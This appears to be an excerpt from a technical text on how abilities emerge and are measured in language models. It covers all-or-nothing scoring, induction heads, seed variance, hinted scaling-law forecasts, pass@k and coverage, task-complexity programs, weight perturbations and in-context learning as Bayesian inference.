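*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's examples, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. GPT-3's score on a set of short arithmetic problems was close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, or 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA stayed close to zero until about 10²³ FLOPs, or 68 billion parameters. Only at about that scale did LaMDA begin to do better on word problems when prompted to write out its steps than when asked for the answer directly.

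Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their cases shows that an ability can appear even after scores have stayed flat as models grew. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that next-token prediction might be part of the reason. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same kind of objective and about eight times as much compute.

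The threshold for a given ability can change. Wei and colleagues noted that better training text could lower it, which fits the large gains developers later got from mid-training.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

In a 2023 reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer counts only if every step is right, and errors are independent. If p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps, then:

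accuracy ≈ pⁿ

Beth's cookie problem has three steps. A longer problem might have ten:

| Chance of getting each step right | Score on three-step problems | Score on ten-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% |

Each improvement in the left-hand column is smaller than the one before, but the score on ten-step problems rises by 32 points and then by 55. A tester who saw only the ten-step scores might think the model had suddenly learned to reason.

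Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew. When they instead counted how many characters they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size.

A short test can miss a small ability. A model that gets one problem in 1,000 right has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-problem test. When researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

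Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, since a model gets no credit for giving the right option more probability until that option becomes its top choice. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had listed as emergent appeared under multiple-choice scoring or exact matching of the answer.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they gave the correct answers more probability even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. The all-or-nothing score also still matters when a smoother measure is available, because a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake usually still ends in the wrong answer.

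Some jumps remain even under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests by the probability they gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

### A sudden change inside the network

Researchers have found some abrupt changes by looking inside networks as they train. Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads. Each head gives the earlier tokens different weights, called its attention pattern, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights.

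Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Beth Marlow" and later mentions "Beth" again. The first head has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Marlow" is marked with "Beth". At the second "Beth", the other head, called the induction head, finds the token with that mark and raises the probability that "Marlow" comes next. The procedure also works on random tokens, so the model has learned a general rule.

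In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the change, their loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Afterwards the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. The change produced a visible bump in the loss curve, but Olsson and colleagues point out that most interesting changes, such as learning arithmetic, would be "microscopic" on that curve.

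The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. Single-layer models cannot combine two heads to form an induction head, and they barely improved. But when the researchers changed the design so that one head was enough, single-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small trained models also removed much of the benefit they got from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as the improvement, so it is less clear how far these heads explain learning from examples in a prompt.

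*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar jump in a simpler setting. A small model first learned to guess between the two labels in its prompt, then reached 99.99% accuracy as the induction circuit formed. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models slowly built internal features that had little effect on their performance before they abruptly mastered the task.

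### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many such jumps. In their hypothesis, prediction requires a very large number of separate skills, or quanta, and a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Models learn the most useful skills first. The kth skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable loss after n skills is:

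Lₙ − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α)

With α = 1, about 6% of the avoidable loss remains after the model learns 10 skills, and about 0.6% after it learns 100. The model still learns each skill all at once, but later skills apply to so few tokens that the average loss falls smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Loss on each task dropped suddenly, while the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly.

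If the hypothesis is right, adding relevant text should also make an ability appear earlier. An ability that takes a million examples to learn would appear after 10 billion tokens if one token in 10,000 provides an example, and after 100 million if one token in 100 does.

Real text fits the hypothesis less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a series of open models, and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which would mean that several skills contribute to the same prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with longer training. The hypothesis is still useful for deriving formulas, such as the scaling law in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) for developers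 who are short of text. In that law, both the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text limit how many skills a model can learn.

### Why identical training runs can differ

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small Transformers from 200 random seeds at each size. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

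At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have seen a jump and taken it for a threshold. No model with a single layer succeeded, so there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

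All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted digit, a continuous measure, and the runs still formed two groups.

The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters. Researchers reset its last layer with 80 different random seeds, then continued training each version on news articles mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the format. The loss on the training text showed no such split, so it could not be used to predict which runs would fail. Resetting a layer takes less compute than pretraining a model 80 times, but it is only a substitute for doing so.

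A forecast for a single run should include the chance of success as well as the expected score. If 30% of runs succeed with an average score of 80% and the rest score zero, the expected score is 24%, but hardly any run will score close to that.

### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connected this randomness to changes in attention. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each training run. The tasks were simple:

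- copying a sequence of numbers
- completing a word that had appeared earlier
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something

For each model, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most likely one. The probability of that token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, so the cut-off did not create the jump. Models of the same size learned the same task at very different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the sequence, while some smaller models never did.

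The jumps coincided with new attention patterns. In the copying task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. Both had previously spread their attention almost evenly. Useful patterns like these are sparse, meaning that only a few of the earlier tokens matter.

To test whether the attention patterns were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads was enough to recover most of the jump in probability, and so to make the ability appear earlier. The earlier model could evidently do most of the necessary computation but had not yet learned which tokens to attend to. The two checkpoints were at most 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so this shows only that the rest of the network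 was ready shortly before the ability appeared.

Artificial tasks gave further evidence. In one, each output depended on three of 16 input digits. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right digits, the model learned almost immediately. In another task, models made no progress in 10,000 steps when the relevant information was in a long sequence, but learned quickly with the same kind of help. Adding more attention heads also sped up learning. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which may partly explain why larger models learn sooner.

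The language models in these experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were much simpler than a word problem. Even within one task, the ability appeared at different times for different prompts. A model's GSM8K score could therefore rise gradually even if it learned to solve each problem suddenly.

### Forecasting through the loss

One way to forecast a score that is still near zero is to use a measure that is already improving. The Marin team first predicts how much probability a larger model will give to correct answers, then uses results from other developers' models to convert that probability into a score. The team needs those results because Marin's smaller Delphi models score too low to show how this probability relates to the score.

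This conversion may not transfer between models with different training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their sizes or designs differ, but only if they were trained on the same mixture of text. Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters for GSM8K had a similar weakness. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolated reliably.

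Averaging the loss over all tokens also discards useful information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's task scores from its losses on individual tokens and its scores so far. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual curve fitted to the average loss, even though the researchers gave the usual method the true future loss. But the network needs scores from the first 20% of a run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

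### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues developed a method that works with the task score itself. Small models may solve almost no word problems unaided, but they solve more when they get help, and the amount of help they need shows how close they are to succeeding alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several small models of increasing size in the same way.
2. Test each on the same problems with different amounts of help, including none.
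3. Fit one formula to all the scores, with model scale and the amount of help as inputs.
4. Set the help to zero and calculate the score at the larger scale.

The researchers tried three kinds of help. Truncation shows the model the beginning of a correct solution, such as "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" for Beth's cookies. Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. Logit mixing takes a stronger teacher model's scores for each possible next token, multiplies them by the hint level, and adds them to the scores of the model under test.

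The formula is an S-shaped curve with a floor:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the hint level, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The β values determine how much training compute and hints matter.

The formula assumes that help can replace scale at a fixed rate. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4. Showing half the solution then adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the sum inside the brackets, the same as using ten times as much compute. If a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 20% with half the solution, the forecast for a model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs is 20% with no help. In the researchers' tests, this assumption held better for some kinds of help and some models than for others.

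For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt. Using models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

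Truncation and masking each worked less well on their own on Delphi, because weak models can't use a written hint well. Models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% with truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole worked solution. Averaging the two methods' forecasts helped because one method's were too high and the other's too low.

Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 in tests of Delphi and several families of post-trained models on GSM8K and two much harder benchmarks. The ordinary method sometimes failed completely. For example, it predicted from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models that the largest would score almost 100% on competition mathematics, but that model scored 12%. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was off by 3 points.

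Hints can also help a developer choose between models that all score near zero, such as models trained on different candidate texts. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that solved fewer than 1% of competition problems. One attempt per problem with hints ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without hints. Sampling many unaided answers can also reveal weak abilities, but it takes more compute.

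### What the forecasts still need

Random seeds affect these forecasts too. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra Delphi models to average over several seeds at each small scale. Their average error with logit mixing was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 points when they used only the original runs, most of which had a single seed. The largest model also had only one seed, so nobody knows how much its 25.9% would vary if Marin trained it again.

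Delphi was the only one of the five model families designed as a series for studying scale, with one recipe for the training text. The GSM8K result is therefore the clearest test of the method, but it is a single case. The main comparisons also left out families in which every model scored zero on a test, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

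All three kinds of help, as van Adrichem and colleagues used them, require correct written solutions. GSM8K includes these, but they are harder to get for problems that few people can solve. Logit mixing also requires a suitable teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the model under test. When the researchers tested post-trained models with a teacher from the same model family, the teacher's solutions often mentioned the hint and the forecasts were poor.

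The developer also has to name the ability in advance, because every hint is for a particular problem. Michaud and colleagues' method of grouping a model's predictions into skills can find skills that nobody had listed, but only in a model that has already been trained.

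## Measuring what a pretrained model can already do

A developer can test the base model after pretraining, but one attempt per problem is a poor test. The model may solve a word problem only occasionally, or may solve it but put the answer somewhere the scoring code doesn't check. Researchers have therefore sampled many answers per problem, searched for the shortest program that gets the model to a given score, and made small random changes to the weights to see whether the score improves.

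### Sampling many answers

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves Beth's cookie problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The pass@100 for a whole test is the average over its problems.

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and used this formula:

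pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of the 200 answers are correct, a random set of 100 misses both about 25% of the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 75%. Putting 2/200 into the first formula instead gives 63%, but that method is biased. For a model with a true success rate of 1%, it would average about 55% over many such tests, while the second formula would average the correct 63%.

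GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, solved 11.6% of a set of short programming problems in one attempt and 27.7% within 100 attempts. The result depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one smaller model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% at least once in 10,000. But more attempts did not help on a set of programming contest problems, where none of the eight Pythia models solved any, perhaps because their training text contained too little code.

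A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if it can be identified. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of MATH problems at least once when given 100 attempts at each, and 98.4% when given 10,000. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model trained to score answers, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the correct answer was a guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved all of the problems within 8,192 attempts, but a program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would have a pass@100 of about 97%. Some of the small Pythia model's 57% on MATH may also be luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers.

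On GSM8K, guessing seems to matter less. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the answer in the key, and the reasoning was sound in 96. Of the 15 solutions they took from problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, 11 were sound, one was not, and three matched a wrong answer in the key. The larger, stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, which lowered its pass@k score.

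*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, that counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. Because reading solutions by hand is slow, it uses a language model to judge the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested such judges on 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% after the researchers changed a number in the middle of each one. Two judges' verdicts depended mostly on the final answer, which pass@k already checks, and the third judge accepted most solutions even when the final answer was wrong. The study also found that raising the limit on answer length could change pass@64 by more than 50 points, so a pass@k score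 means little without the token limit.

Another remedy is to measure how reliably the model solves each problem. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In their example, model A solves every problem in half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As k grows, A's pass@k approaches 100% while B's stays at 50%, but Cover@0.8 is zero for A and 50% for B.

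Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

Pass@1 gives equal weight to every success rate, while pass@100 puts more than 99% of its weight on success rates below 5%, so it mostly measures whether a model can solve a problem at all.

### Why the loss does not settle it

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied what pretraining has to achieve for repeated sampling to work. They compare the probability of a whole response in the training data with the probability that the model gives it:

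Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. This coverage profile is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times rarer than they are in the data, so lower is better. Suppose one solution follows the cookie problem 2% of the time in the data, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The model makes it 200 times too rare, which counts as a failure at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

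N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where a checker picks the best of N answers. With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N works if the model's coverage profile is good, and that it cannot work otherwise.

Cross-entropy loss contains less information because it is an average, which can hide a few very bad cases. A model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio in the formula above. Suppose the data contain only correct solutions. Model A gives the solutions to every problem a tenth of their proper probability. Model B matches the data on three-quarters of the problems, but gives the solutions to the rest a ten-thousandth of their proper probability. Both produce nonsense the rest of the time. The two models have the same loss,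 even though Model B solves a quarter of the problems in only one of every 10,000 attempts on average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | ¼ × ln 10,000 ≈ 2.3 |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0% | 25% |
| Problems solved in one attempt | 10% | 75% |
| Problems solved at least once in 100 attempts | almost 100% | 75% |

The two losses are identical, yet B is far better with one attempt and A is better with 100.

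The KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

For models A and B, the limit is 2.3/3.6, or 64%, at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it is 28%, compared with B's actual figure of 25%. For long solutions the limit is usually too loose to be useful, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. A model that loses only 0.05 nats per token has a divergence of 10 nats over a 200-token solution. Its limit at N = 100 is above 100%, and lowering that to 50% would take about 1.3 billion attempts.

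Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose one solution in 1,000 uses an unusual method. A training set of 500 solutions has a 61% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the model that fits it best gives the method a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite but leaves only 0.1% of solutions uncovered. Chen, Huang and colleagues study a two-outcome (Bernoulli) version of this case and show that the coverage failure after n examples is at most about 1/n, times a factor that depends on how certain one wants to be that the bound holds.

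Their main theorem extends this to much richer models. As the number of training examples grows, next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and the coverage guarantee does not explicitly depend on response length. This happens because the training loss is logarithmic. When a model gives a training response a probability N times too low, its loss rises by log N, so a model that does this for many responses cannot be the best fit to the data. In small graph-search experiments, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage stayed about the same.

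The theorem assumes that the data contain good answers. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a coverage failure of 2% at N/10 can become an error of about 20% on the task. If none are correct, the theorem gives no guarantee. It also assumes that some model of the chosen type can match the data exactly, and it describes the model that best fits the training set. Real training only approaches that fit, and the paper proves that plain gradient descent can produce a model with worse coverage on longer responses.

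Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for ordinary web text, because the true probability of each response is unknown. But developers can still use coverage to choose between checkpoints. In the graph experiments, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one for repeated sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament that compares checkpoints in pairs. For each checkpoint, it counts the held-out responses to which that checkpoint gives a probability at least N times lower than the other does. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count in any comparison is lowest. In their experiments, it had a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

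### The shortest program that reaches a score

Sampling shows whether correct answers are in the model, but not how much a developer would have to add to get them reliably. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this addition in bits. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

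C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model with weights θ. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a suitable model, it might need only a few lines of instructions. The researchers developed the measure to state precisely the hypothesis that post-training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

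No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the shortest that reached each score. Some programs contained a prompt with worked examples, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed the prompts and training examples with the model itself, because text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. Python and its libraries did not count toward a program's length.

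The tested checkpoints mostly came from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training. With an empty prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. These scores are better evidence about broad pretraining than the model's 80.6% after mid-training.

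The best program got the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 67.6% and was about 600 kilobytes long, whereas no program got the same model above 1.1% when its weights were chosen at random. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, reached its best score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so the program probably contained a complete set of fine-tuned weights. The SmolLM3 result shows that pretraining was a good starting point for more training, but it is little evidence that the model already had the ability.

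After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved either model's score. In some cases, programs shorter than a kilobyte were enough for strong performance. Post-training had therefore moved into the weights most of what the programs used to supply. Part of this effect may be specific to GSM8K, because both models' post-training data included its training problems.

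These lengths are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program. There is no good estimate of C(T_δ), the length without a model, so nobody can yet measure how much information a model contains about word problems.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for abilities in the neighbourhood of a model's weights. They define solution density as the chance that a small random change improves the score by at least a margin m:

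δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the score on the task, θ is the weights, and ε is normally distributed noise, drawn independently for each weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in the main experiments. If 30 of 500 altered models gain at least 5 points on GSM8K, the solution density at that margin is 6%.

One experiment tested 500 randomly altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models had already been post-trained, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. On GSM8K, the share of altered models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On the number puzzle Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. If the changes had only a trivial effect on the score, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original by luck, so these figures are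 less impressive than they look. The share that improved by a clear margin, such as 5 points, is better evidence, and it also rose with size.

The altered models appeared to specialize in particular tasks. Gan and Isola ranked them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story. In larger models, the rankings on different tasks were less correlated, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to harm others. Chance differences in test scores would also lower these correlations, so the evidence for specialization is weaker than the evidence that improvements are common.

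To use the improvements, the researchers developed RandOpt, which makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on 200 training problems, keeps the best 50, and has them vote on each new answer. The method calculates no gradients, but *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) points out that the search needs one generated answer for every altered model and training problem, or up to a million answers here. Each new question then requires 50 more.

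RandOpt raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score on GSM8K from 78.5% to 85.0%, while a majority vote among the unaltered model's answers reached 79.5%. It did not improve a small GPT-2 model's score on Countdown, and a model without pretraining stayed near zero.

Much of the gain came from better formatting. Gan and Isola prompted the model to give its final answer after a particular marker, and a strict checker rejected answers placed anywhere else. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RandOpt reached 86.7% on GSM8K. About three-fifths of the newly correct answers (19.0 percentage points) were to problems that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and the rest (12.3 points) were to problems that it had got wrong.

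The rest may have little to do with experts hidden near the weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains from RandOpt and then left the weights alone. They gave every token in the vocabulary a small random bonus or penalty, which stayed the same for all problems, and made many such versions of one frozen model. As in RandOpt, they kept the best versions and let them vote. GSM8K scores for the post-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 were:

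| Method | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 87.5% |
| Majority vote among its own sampled answers | 89.4% |
| RandOpt | 89.8% |
| Random bonuses for tokens, with selection and voting | 91.9% |

Differences of a point or two on this test could be chance, but random changes to the weights clearly had no advantage. On Countdown, changing a single layer also recovered much of RandOpt's gain. Dufour and colleagues explain this by showing that a small change to the weights mostly shifts the scores of possible next tokens. A linear approximation of these shifts reproduced about 90% of the resulting changes in the top-ranked token. They argue that the gains arise because the altered models give varied answers, testing removes the bad models, and voting removes many of the remaining mistakes.

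Solution density could still be meaningful despite these results. Gan and Isola measured it on single altered models, without voting, and Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments also stopped at 7 billion parameters. But a high density is weak evidence of hidden skill at word problems if random preferences for certain tokens can produce the same improvement.

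### When the measures disagree

No study seems to have applied all of these measures to one base model. The definitions still allow some predictions for four imaginary models on GSM8K:

| Base model | Pass@100 | Program needed for 80% | Solution density at a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves most problems but usually puts the answer in the wrong place | High | One sentence | Probably high |
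| Solves each problem in 1% of attempts, with sound reasoning | 63% | Depends on why it usually fails | Probably low |
| Calculates well but doesn't know how many things are in a dozen, on a test full of dozens | Low, apart from guesses | One sentence | Low |
| Already solves 98% of problems | Almost 100% | Almost none | 0% |

The second model is the hardest to judge because its pass@100 of 63% doesn't show why it fails. If it seldom writes out its steps, a short prompt might fix that. If it makes a different mistake each time, the developer may need to train it further, and the program would have to include the training examples or the new weights.

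The model that lacks the definition of a dozen shows the opposite problem. Sampling makes it look incapable, although the developer only has to supply the fact that a dozen is 12. Task complexity includes that fact as part of the program, so it correctly reflects how little help the model needs.

Solution density is the least suitable of the three for measuring an ability because it compares a model only with itself. It is zero for the model that solves 98% of problems, since that score cannot rise by 5 points, and it could also be zero for a model that solves none. Gan and Isola found the same effect in a small network they had trained only to continue straight lines. The network did this almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve it.

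A developer could start on word problems by sampling 200 answers to each of a few hundred problems, with a generous token limit and a checker that accepts any sensible format. Reading some of the rare correct solutions would show whether they came from reasoning or luck. If the reasoning is sound, the easiest next step is to try short prompts, since each one that works also lowers the known upper limit on the task's complexity.

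## Drawing out an ability with prompts

A base model has learned to continue many kinds of text. After Beth's cookie problem, a web page might give a full solution, a bare answer, a second problem or a pupil's mistake. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can make one of these continuations much more likely than the others. This is why very short programs could raise Olmo 3's GSM8K score so much.

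### Inferring the task from examples

When a prompt contains examples of a task and the model then does the task on a new case, researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is working out which task is under way. Ordinary documents stay on one subject and in one format, so a good predictor of text has to infer both from what it has read so far. The same skill works on a list of examples:

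p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum is over all the tasks the prompt might belong to. As the examples make one task more probable, its predictions come to dominate the output.

Suppose a prompt lists English words, each followed by a French one. Before the first pair, the model gives translation a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each pair is five times likelier if the task is translation than if it is something else. By Bayes' rule, each pair then multiplies the odds by five:

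| Examples | Odds of translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | 93% |

An instruction can also help identify the task. If the words "Translate into French" are 20 times more likely when the task is translation than when it isn't, they raise the probability of translation from 10% to 69% before any examples. In this account, neither the instruction nor the examples teach the model French, so a model that hadn't already learned French would assign translation a 93% probability and still fail at it.

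Lists of examples are unusual text, which complicates the argument. In a biography, a nationality is usually followed by an occupation, but in a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it is followed by another name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more information about the task than these odd transitions obscure. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that a mixture of hidden Markov models, a fairly simple random process, generated the text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof therefore does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

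Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Networks trained on text without the hidden tasks did not develop in-context learning. The order of the examples affected accuracy. In some settings a prompt with no examples worked better than one with a few, as had also happened with GPT-3.

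### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

The main evidence against a purely Bayesian account comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They describe a medical trial in which the order of the patients is irrelevant. Suppose a model has the results for 50 patients and predicts the result for one more. Alternatively, it could first make up results for several other patients and then predict. The made-up results contain no new information, so averaged over many made-up sets, the two predictions should be the same:

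p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the known results, and k is how far ahead the model predicts. Any Bayesian learner that treats order as irrelevant satisfies this equation, which statisticians call the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. The property held when the models generated a few results, but their predictions drifted when they generated many. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

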